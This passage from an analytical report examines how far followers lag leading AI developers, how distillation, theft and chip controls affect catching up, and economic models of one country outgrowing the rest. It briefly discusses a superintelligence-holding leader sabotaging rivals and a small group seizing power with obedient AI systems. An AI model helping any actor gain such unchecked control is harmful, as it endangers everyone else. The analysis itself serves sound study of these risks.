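Among the largest American companies, the lag is barely measurable. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, passed between OpenAI and Google four times. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-5 by more than three points in November, but the margin in each later change was about one point or less, well within the margin of error. In late April 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of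 one another. The top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so four points was less than four months of progress.

Chinese developers are further back. They make nearly all of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones also roughly measures China's lag. Epoch AI estimates that this lag averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

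The test is lenient. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag should mean a gap of about 5 points, and a six-month lag about 7. Epoch measured the average gap directly at 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. In an earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, so open-weight models have not been narrowing the gap.

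Tests that developers cannot prepare for show a longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them secret, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of a set of public contest mathematics problems, but on a secret test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. Epoch suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

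GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out within a day of each other, so the comparison also shows how much difference in capability a lag of this length made at one moment. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

A later Chinese model did somewhat better. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

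Hacking matters particularly for a decisive advantage because a leader might use it to disable its rivals, and they might use it to steal from the leader. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on the separate tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did little to get the best out of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

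AISI warned that these results could not show whether followers would reproduce the jump in hacking ability that the leading closed models had made in April 2026. The first evidence indicated that they had not done so by July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, the new Chinese model, completed an average of 17 steps of the same network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of them.

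In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model as of October, was six to seven months behind on hacking. Barry used a different index from AISI's tests, so the two figures do not show that the lag had grown. Epoch AI's list of its work, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about seven months on working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. It also reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A model half a year behind can still do real damage, which matters if a decisive advantage requires being able to counter every move a rival could make.

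The most recent figures conflict. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that Chinese models will fall as much as nine months behind, because American companies and officials are making it harder for Chinese developers to copy models and rent chips. Raschka's count for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not support that forecast so far.

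### What the leader keeps back

All these lags are measured between public releases. Epoch points out that its estimate may be too low because the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Its table lists a mathematical research system from Google DeepMind as unreleased, with no score.

Any time a company spends using a model internally before releasing it adds to the visible lag. If that period is three months, and a rival matches the model six months after release, the rival is nine months behind. During an intelligence explosion, the most important models would be those doing AI research inside the company, and outsiders might never test them. A leader could also keep releasing modest improvements while its internal systems pulled far ahead, so that the published lag stayed at four months while the real lag grew.

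### How followers catch up

The most ordinary way for rivals to catch up is to read published research. The leader tries many ideas, most of which fail, and then describes one that works, so followers can skip the failures. Even a bare announcement can help, because rivals learn from it which direction is worth funding. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. It published a chart showing that its models did better when they had more computing power for thinking, but kept the training method largely secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the first really capable open-weight model of this kind. By contrast, open-weight developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

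Following takes fewer resources than leading because a follower avoids so many dead ends. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5 on CAISI's tests, and Epoch estimates that its training used about a seventh of the computing power. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and some of the saving will have come from eight months of general progress in training methods. The comparison also leaves out the experiments a leader must run to learn which training run is worth doing. A rival that wanted to overtake the leader would have to run such experiments too, but it may only need to stay close behind to keep the leader in check.

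Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, lets a follower copy a system without knowing how its makers built it. The follower submits a huge number of questions and tasks to the leader's paid service, then trains its own model to give similar answers. The answers are more useful if they include step-by-step reasoning, since the follower's model can learn the steps as well as the result. Distillation works only on models the follower can query, so it tends to bring the follower up to the level of the models the leader sells.

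Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that distillation explains much of Chinese developers' recent progress, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny this. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation of American models by Chinese companies in July 2026, less than a week after the release of Kimi K3. The White House hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. The article adds that AI companies treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service because it is unclear whether copyright law protects a model's weights.

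Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. An engineer who has spent two years training large models knows which promising ideas failed and which settings make a training run collapse, and few papers record either. A spy inside the company can pass on the same knowledge while the work is still going on.

Rivals can catch up fastest by stealing the leader's model weights. The weights are a file, so a thief who copies it immediately has the leader's model as it was that day. With today's models, the thief would still need to learn how to build the next one. If the stolen model could do AI research by itself, the thief would also gain the leader's research ability and could then progress about as fast as its chips allowed.

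RAND, an American research institute, has sorted defences against such theft into five levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand the most capable states' ordinary operations, and level 5 their top-priority operations. Few things would be a higher priority for an intelligence service than a rival's superintelligence, so a controller who wanted to keep sole possession of one would need level 5.

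### Shutting followers out

A leading company could block several of these routes by keeping its best models to itself. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, and rivals may not learn what is possible if the company announces nothing. But the company would give up the income from selling access, which it may need to buy chips.

Some developers are already sharing less. According to @IT, Meta moved from its open-weight Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, Moonshot AI attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, and developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning from customers. If Chinese models now fall further behind on tests their developers haven't seen, that will be evidence that those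 developers had relied heavily on distillation to keep up. Rivals will still have at least the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall them.

Restrictions on chips can slow a follower even if it knows everything the leader knows, because it needs chips to train a model and more chips to run many copies at once. American export controls limit sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese developers had been renting them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Department of Commerce has tightened the rules on such rentals, and that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is trying to switch to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, so in the long run export controls may give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips.

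Chips would probably matter more once AI research is automated. Today a follower with few chips can still employ many talented researchers, but when AI systems are the researchers, the number of chips limits how many can work at once. A follower with a perfect copy of the leader's model but a tenth of the leader's chips would have roughly a tenth of the workforce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that anyone who believes in racing to build powerful AI has a reason to slow competitors down as well as to speed up their own work. Chip controls are the main peaceful way to slow competitors.

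### Would leaks stop when machines do the research?

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo debated this with Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the two papers on the software intelligence explosion discussed earlier. Kokotajlo had once been unsure whether human spying and leaking would be slow enough to preserve a lead, but by the time of this debate he was much more confident that they would be.

Suppose engineers need six months to work out how a new product was made. If the leader's AI is advancing technology at 100 times the normal rate, it will make 50 years' worth of progress in those six months, and the copy will be useless by the time it is ready. Kokotajlo also thought that leaks would mostly stop, because the number of people who understand the important secrets would fall towards zero as AI systems took over the research. Foreign agents couldn't get jobs at a company staffed by AI systems, and he thought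 it would be far easier to stop those systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. He was fairly confident that a leader deep into an intelligence explosion would also be much harder to hack.

Davidson accepted that spying and hacking would decrease, but he doubted they had ever accounted for more than a small part of the spread of technology. He thought selling and announcing products mattered more, citing o1 as an example. He also asked why designing something new should speed up more than copying it. A rival copying a product starts with clues, such as the product itself, and can use AI too. If copying speeds up as much as invention, the rival is no further behind than it would be today.

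Kokotajlo replied that the follower would not have equally good AI. If its AI made its engineers only 20 times faster, they would need nine days for the six-month job, and in that time the leader would make two and a half years' worth of progress. He took his estimate of the gap from *AI 2027*, a forecast he helped write. In that scenario, when the leader's AI makes software research 100 times faster, a project six months behind still lacks AI that can match the best human researchers.

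Davidson conceded that if the explosion were that steep, a six-month lead would be a much bigger advantage than the one the United States had held over China in the past 70 years. He agreed that a country without its own leading AI might then be too slow at copying to catch up. The two still disagreed about whether followers would have to rely on inferior AI. Davidson pointed out that if two American projects were about equally advanced, each would have a strong reason to sell its best systems abroad, and foreign companies could use them to copy American technology. A single project with no close competitor could forbid its customers to use its systems this way.

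The close race among American companies in 2026 supports Davidson on this point, though an intelligence explosion could put one company far ahead within months. The company with almost no human researchers that Kokotajlo describes is still some way off. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in October, AI agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They did 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the coding for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to its research, so they still know its secrets and can take them elsewhere.

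Davidson's other answer was that followers would catch up once the leader's software neared its ceiling, and would have time to recover if building new industry took many more years. Kokotajlo thought that a company or country with superintelligence would foresee this and use its few months' head start to sabotage its rivals or outmanoeuvre them politically. Davidson called this possibly Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because a leader that held everyone else back for years would have a massive advantage, however quickly they could otherwise have copied it.

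## Could the leading country outgrow the rest of the world?

The leading country might not need to sabotage its rivals if its economy could grow until theirs hardly mattered. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson thought that a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He called the essay speculative and set aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

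### Growth that depends on size

The argument starts from the point when AI and robots can do practically all human work, which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but not more workers. With AGI it could build workers too, so more output would buy more labour, which would produce more output. Combined with existing economic feedback loops, this might make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

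He illustrates the argument with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The equation holds when an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. An economy of 60 therefore begins by growing one and a half times as fast as an economy of 40, and the difference widens as it pulls ahead. When kt reaches 0.010, their outputs are 150 and 67, and the larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60% to 69%. At 0.015 they are 600 and 100, and its share is 86%. By the time its share is 99%, the larger economy has grown 196-fold and the smaller one threefold.

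Both economies again follow the 1/(T−t) curve, with the larger one a fixed number of years ahead. At today's growth rate of about 3%, a country whose output is 50% larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead. Davidson points out that if output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings. The leader would then produce 128 times as much as its rival, or more than 99% of their combined output. He thinks that with the best possible technology, doubling might take only weeks.

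Having more robots and factories doesn't by itself make an economy grow faster. A country with twice as many has twice the output to reinvest, but it also has twice as much to enlarge, so its growth rate is the same. Research can make a larger economy grow faster, because the economy can pay for more of it and use each discovery in more factories. But if the smaller economy could use all the same discoveries, both would grow at the same rate and their shares would stay at 60% and 40%. The equation describes economies that exchange neither goods nor ideas.

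### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade freely grow partly as a single economy, so a large group of them could outgrow any one country that stayed outside. If every country gained AGI at once and all the others traded with one another but not with the United States, the US share of world output under Davidson's equation would fall from about 25% to less than 5% by the time kt reached 0.012. A country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

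Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce most of the world's output. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's share of world output grew eightfold. American output is now about a third of everyone else's. If that ratio also grew eightfold, it would reach 8:3, and the US would produce 73% of the total. The same increase would give China two-thirds. But Britain started from a very small share and never came close to half, so its history shows that a technological leader can multiply its share, but not that it can reach a majority.

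The United States probably couldn't reach a majority of world output through hard bargaining over trade. A country with a quarter of world output would shrink towards irrelevance if it stopped trading, so it can't extract lopsided terms by threatening to stop. Davidson adds that a century of trade has not brought the United States a majority. The United States and its allies would have an easier start as a bloc, since together they already produce more than half of world output.

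But no country makes everything it needs. Several countries carry out essential steps in making advanced chips, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson replies that the loss might be brief. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. It could use that position to negotiate trade on terms that still let it pull ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. If output were doubling every year, or even every week, that slowdown might seem a small sacrifice for dominance.

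This reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader's output is 60 and everyone else's is 40, and the break cuts the leader's output by two-thirds but the others' by only a third, because they hold more of the scarce parts of the supply chain. The leader then has 20 and the others have about 27, so the equation now favours the others. Countries that fear domination therefore have a reason to make themselves hard to replace. *How to make the future better*, an essay on the long-term future, suggests that democracies other than the United States build up their role in chip production, as one way to stop a single country from becoming hegemonic.

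### Would the leader have to keep its technology at home?

Copying has kept followers within months of the leader in AI, and it could also keep other countries close to the leader across the whole economy. During the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that others had invented. A government that wanted to prevent copying would have to protect physical products as well as software. Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop a rival from obtaining even one new chip, phone or robot to take apart.

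But a sample or a description may not be enough. According to *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025), Americans who tried to copy English water-powered cotton spinning from hearsay failed to build a profitable mill. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in England, built a viable one within a year. He had emigrated even though Britain had made it illegal for skilled textile workers to leave. If AI systems held most of a country's know-how, fewer people could take it abroad by emigrating, but someone who stole a copy of one of those systems would take far more know-how than Slater did.

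Sharing only some discoveries slows a leader down but doesn't stop it. Suppose half the benefit of every discovery leaks across the border, so that each economy's growth rate depends on its own output plus half of the other's. Starting with 60% of total output, the larger economy still approaches 100%, but it has to grow about 114,000-fold to reach 99%, compared with 196-fold when nothing leaks. The smaller economy would by then have grown about 1,700-fold. The leader might run out of land, energy or new ideas before it grew that much.

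To stop the leaks, a government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. An American company selling robots to a German one would not usually charge for what other German companies learned by studying the robots. Davidson notes that the American government could in principle allow such sales only when foreigners paid for that knowledge too, but this would take very impressive coordination. Forbidding the sales would make the United States poorer for a time while increasing its share of a smaller world economy. Cutting off fellow democracies to gain dominance would also offend many Americans.

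Davidson also gives a reason to expect new industry to develop abroad. The leader in AI would have abundant cognitive labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. Combining the two would be most profitable. American AI systems might tell German workers how to use German machines to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to provide this service, most of the profit might go to the Germans. The US government could ban the service, but American companies would then lose much of their revenue, and perhaps some customers to Chinese competitors.

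An American company with a monopoly might instead charge so much that it kept most of the gains, and over time it could buy up foreign factories. It might also instruct its AI systems not to help anyone copy its technology. Davidson leaves open how far this could go. The company would not automatically govern the countries where it owned factories. Germany's government, for example, could tax or seize a factory there unless something prevented it.

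He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block the spread of its technology. He considers this the most uncertain part of his argument. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group might also attempt this after first seizing power in the United States. With obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy, the group could forbid trade that a democracy with competing companies would allow.

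In his comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo denied that the effort would have to be large. If he is right that leaks and copying could not keep pace with automated research, the leader could outgrow the others almost by default. But followers would have strong reason to copy faster. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

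### Would the winning bloc hold together?

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of world output. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join, for fear of losing in a later round.

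Davidson gives several reasons why fear of a later split might not deter the members. People already take such risks, for example by staging coups that make later coups against them more likely. The members might use AI to make binding promises never to split. They might also share an ideology, such as liberal democracy, that a smaller group couldn't use to justify turning against the rest. If the leader were a single country, its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the points about ideology and government most convincing.

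However, a bloc would not be a single unchecked controller if its leading member needed the other members' chips, factories and markets. As long as these allies could withdraw them and join the countries outside the bloc, the leader would have to take their wishes into account. The allies would lose this influence if the leader produced more than half of the bloc's output and could replace what they supplied. The alliance would then have helped the leader reach the point where it could outgrow every other country, including its allies.

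### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country able to use all of the sun's energy could perhaps increase its output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. Davidson suggests that a country might use a temporary lead to claim nearly all the resources of the solar system. It would then control more than 99.9% of the resources in use, and perhaps eventually everything beyond the solar system.

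He is unsure whether a country could do this without already being dominant. A country with 60% of world output might obtain only 60% of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. Other countries would compete harder if they expected the winner to rule them. But the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, or the first to arrive might gain a decisive head start. Taking unclaimed resources would also be harder to defend legally than out-producing rivals, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate the moon or other celestial bodies.

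Even dividing the solar system's resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary advantage permanent. Suppose that better technology has raised the leader's share of world output to 90%. Once technology approaches its limits, other countries can catch up and the leader's share will fall. But if the leader has already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, it can keep its share even after everyone has equally good technology. *How to make the future better* gives the same reason for treating space governance as important.

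*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum essay, describes one actor outgrowing the others by settling the solar system. In a comment on it, Davidson guessed that output on Earth could still grow by so many orders of magnitude that a leader would gain a decisive advantage without leaving the planet, though he said this guess might be wrong. If he is right, it matters less how far off space settlement is.

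### RAND's model

Davidson's equation gives the larger economy an advantage from the start. In Sytsma's (2026) model, from the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a lead can either grow or fade. He calls an advantage decisive when economic feedback widens it until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. The gap may still be small, because the definition concerns the direction in which the two economies are moving.

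The model follows three gaps between a leading bloc and a follower. The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, measures how much more widely its economy uses AI. The hardware gap, h, measures how much more equipment it has for running AI. All of them are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. Their rates of change are

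dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

where y is the gap in income per person. (Several of these letters had other meanings in Davidson and Houlden's model.) The symbols φ, ξ and ψ stand for a temporary head start, which fades after a set period.

The technology gap grows when the leader learns from using AI on a larger scale, with strength β. This learning depends on the AI the leader actually runs, so a hardware shortage limits it. The deployment gap grows because better AI is worth using more widely, with strength ρ, but τ slows this growth when the leader lacks the hardware to run everything it wants. The hardware gap grows because a richer bloc can invest more, with strength μ. Each gap also tends to shrink or grow by itself, which λ represents. A negative λ means the follower gradually catches up.

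The outcome depends mostly on λx. At −0.14, copying and catch-up would halve the logarithm of the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it, turning a fourfold advantage into a twofold one. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion. At 0.25, the logarithm doubles every 2.8 years, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold in 2.8 years, sixteenfold in 5.5 and 256-fold in 8.3. Sytsma notes that the gap would stop widening at some very large size if catching up became easier as the follower fell further behind.

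The income gap depends on technology, deployment and the amount of ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. Sytsma considers one case in which investors quickly supply more capital to the more productive bloc, and another in which capital builds up slowly from savings. Slow investment delays the gap's growth but doesn't change whether it eventually grows.

### When the gaps widen

If λx is positive, the gaps widen throughout practically the whole range of values that Sytsma tried. They can also widen when λx is negative, meaning that technology spreads to the follower. Suppose first that the leader has plenty of hardware. The gaps then widen if

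β·ρ > λx·λz

In words, wider use of AI improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use, faster than the follower can catch up. For example, if λx and λz are both −0.2, their product is 0.04, and β and ρ values of 0.3 each are enough to exceed it.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can learn from more use of AI only after building more equipment. The condition becomes

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

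Here the leader could pull away without an intelligence explosion, because its higher income pays for hardware, which lets it use more AI, improve its technology and earn still more. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.05, β has to exceed 0.6 for this to happen. Scarce hardware makes it harder for the leader to pull away in this example, but if it does, the follower's lower income prevents it from buying the equipment it needs to catch up.

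### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, in eight scenarios of 500 runs each. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the blocs converged and the percentage in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

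| Head start | Converged, fast capital | Converged, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how many runs converged. Starting from equality, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. If the two populations were equal and the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would invest ten times the follower's entire output every year.

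The remaining runs, about 28% of the total, counted as decisive because the feedback favoured the leader, even though the gap did not reach a hundredfold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. A follower with three-quarters of the leader's income might have reason to worry about the trend, but it would hardly be at the leader's mercy.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Hardware investment drove the gap in 80 of the others, and the loop between deployment and learning drove it in the remaining 2. With a positive λx, the leader took about ten years on average to reach that gap. This is much slower than the months-long surges in Davidson and Houlden's estimates, partly because RAND's model includes the rest of the economy.

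### Why the shares are not probabilities

The results in the table depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they don't show that a leader has about an even chance of becoming a hundred times richer. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50. Technology is self-reinforcing when λx is positive, which was the case in about 62.5% of the runs, and practically all of those were bound to diverge. Only the other 37.5% or so had a real chance of converging, and more than half of them did.

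The results are more informative when split by that assumption. Roughly 78% of the approximately 2,500 runs that probably had a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the approximately 1,500 that probably had a negative λx. Someone who gave self-reinforcement a 10% chance but accepted the rest of the model would put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, compared with 51% in the simulations.

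The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma used a fourfold speedup, based on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation might accelerate software research. He then assumed that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after the follower copies what it can. If the follower could copy everything, the same calculation would give zero. The simulations therefore cannot settle Davidson's uncertainty about how fast technology would spread, because they depend on an assumption about it.

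The calculation also gives how much the technology gap grows in a year, whereas λx is the yearly growth per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The calculation would justify a higher λx if the gap were smaller and a lower one if it were larger.

Many of the other values are no better supported. Sytsma says the feedback between deployment and technology has no empirical precedent, so he let β and ρ vary from 0 to 1. He drew all the values independently, although in reality the same conditions might affect several of them. The head starts could also be very large. With average values and fast capital, a two-year head start alone would give the leader about seven times the follower's income, before any feedback or catching up. The scenarios with three- and six-month head starts are closer to the lags between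 AI developers in 2026, though a lead in AI models is not the same as a lead across a whole economy.

Sytsma says the simulations explore what could happen and are not forecasts. They are good evidence that an economic lead can reinforce itself without an intelligence explosion, if AI can replace human labour and the feedback is strong enough. They also indicate that extreme gaps would be rare without an intelligence explosion, at least within 20 years and for the parameter values he tried.

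### Could a follower break the loop?

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own. In what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and the means of building infrastructure. In ecosystem containment, it uses technical standards, government purchasing rules and similar measures to limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries.

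The strongest version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of cases with an intelligence explosion and 92.8% of cases without one. When it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. The strongest version of containment prevented the gap in only 0.8% of cases with an explosion and 19.3% of cases without one. Strong denial that began well before the fivefold gap prevented the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases with an explosion.

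The large difference follows mainly from how Sytsma represented denial. The strongest version of denial lowers λx by 0.06. If λx starts at 0.25, it falls only to 0.19, and the technology gap is still self-reinforcing. A policy that could stop the leader's AI research altogether would look very different, but he did not test one. The 92.8% figure is also based on only about 80 runs.

A country with a fifth of its rival's income would also probably struggle to carry out full-stack denial. It would need control of something the leader could not do without, such as ASML's machines or an essential material, and enough allies to enforce the embargo. The United States can restrict China's access to chips today because it and its allies control so much of the supply chain. A follower could acquire such leverage while the gap was still small, but doing so would be much harder after it had fallen far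 behind.

### Does economic dominance bring command?

Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage "is not a claim about coercive dominance". Whether a richer bloc could rule a poorer one would also depend on institutions, deterrence and the choices both sides made. Again assuming equal populations, a leader a hundred times richer than the follower could spend 3% of its income on its armed forces, and that budget would be three times the size of the follower's whole economy. This would give the leader an enormous advantage in a long conventional war, but it would not by itself make the follower surrender.

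The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, yet the United States has failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. This shows that a country with a far smaller economy can resist effectively for decades. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea has some Chinese protection, which a follower might lack if the leader had outgrown every other country, and because American weapons are not yet advanced enough to reliably destroy North Korea's arsenal.

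CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring the United States or China geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. The AI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS expects that this conversion would sometimes prove unworkable.

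## Would slow adoption and physical production hold a controller back?

A superintelligence might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but its controller would still have to test, mass-produce and deploy the weapon. If those steps stay slow, rivals have time to copy the work or stop it, so even a very large lead in intelligence might give the controller only a modest lead in power.

### How a small fixed part limits the whole

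Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, and one of those years goes on physical tests that nobody can hurry. If AI does the other nine years' work instantly, the programme still takes a year. It has become ten times faster, and extra intelligence won't make it any faster. More generally, if a share f of the work stays at its old speed and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

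1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the work that AI cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole programme can go. If that work takes a tenth of the original time, AI that does the rest 10 times faster than people speeds up the programme 5.3 times. AI that works 100 times faster speeds it up 9.2 times, and AI that works 1,000 times faster speeds it up 9.9 times.

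Physical production has many slow steps. Engineers have to test-fire interceptors to learn whether they can hit a warhead, and each test needs a range, a target and time to study the results. A new factory has to wait for machine tools from other factories and for electricity, which may require a new power station and a line to connect it. A new weapon may need all of these steps, and then soldiers have to learn how to use it.

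Few of these delays are completely fixed by nature. A controller could run many tests at once, replace some with simulations, choose a design that needs fewer tests, or accept a higher risk of failure. If the tests in the ten-year programme took a month instead of a year, the limit would rise from 10 to 120. The strength of the bottleneck argument therefore depends on how much a superintelligence could shorten the slow part, which nobody knows.

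How much these delays matter also depends on the rival. A controller that needs one year has an enormous advantage over a rival that needs ten, but not over one that will have equally good AI in four months.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the influential 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", think that limits of this kind will spread AI's effects over decades. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. In their view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so companies, governments and individuals have many chances to shape its effects after a developer has built it.

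In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Individuals start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and customs adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limits. A model may be capable of a task but too unreliable to sell, and users need time to learn what a product can do. The last stage often requires many parties to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the cost of not modernising it is enormous.

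They don't think self-improving AI would escape these limits. A system can improve its design by rewriting its own software, but that alone won't retrain a workforce or change a law. Narayanan adds that slow adoption holds back research. He thinks AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work, as self-driving cars did over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and object to treating intelligence as the quantity that matters. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they distinguish capability from power to rebut the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. They argue that people gain power from their tools, including AI, so there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with it.

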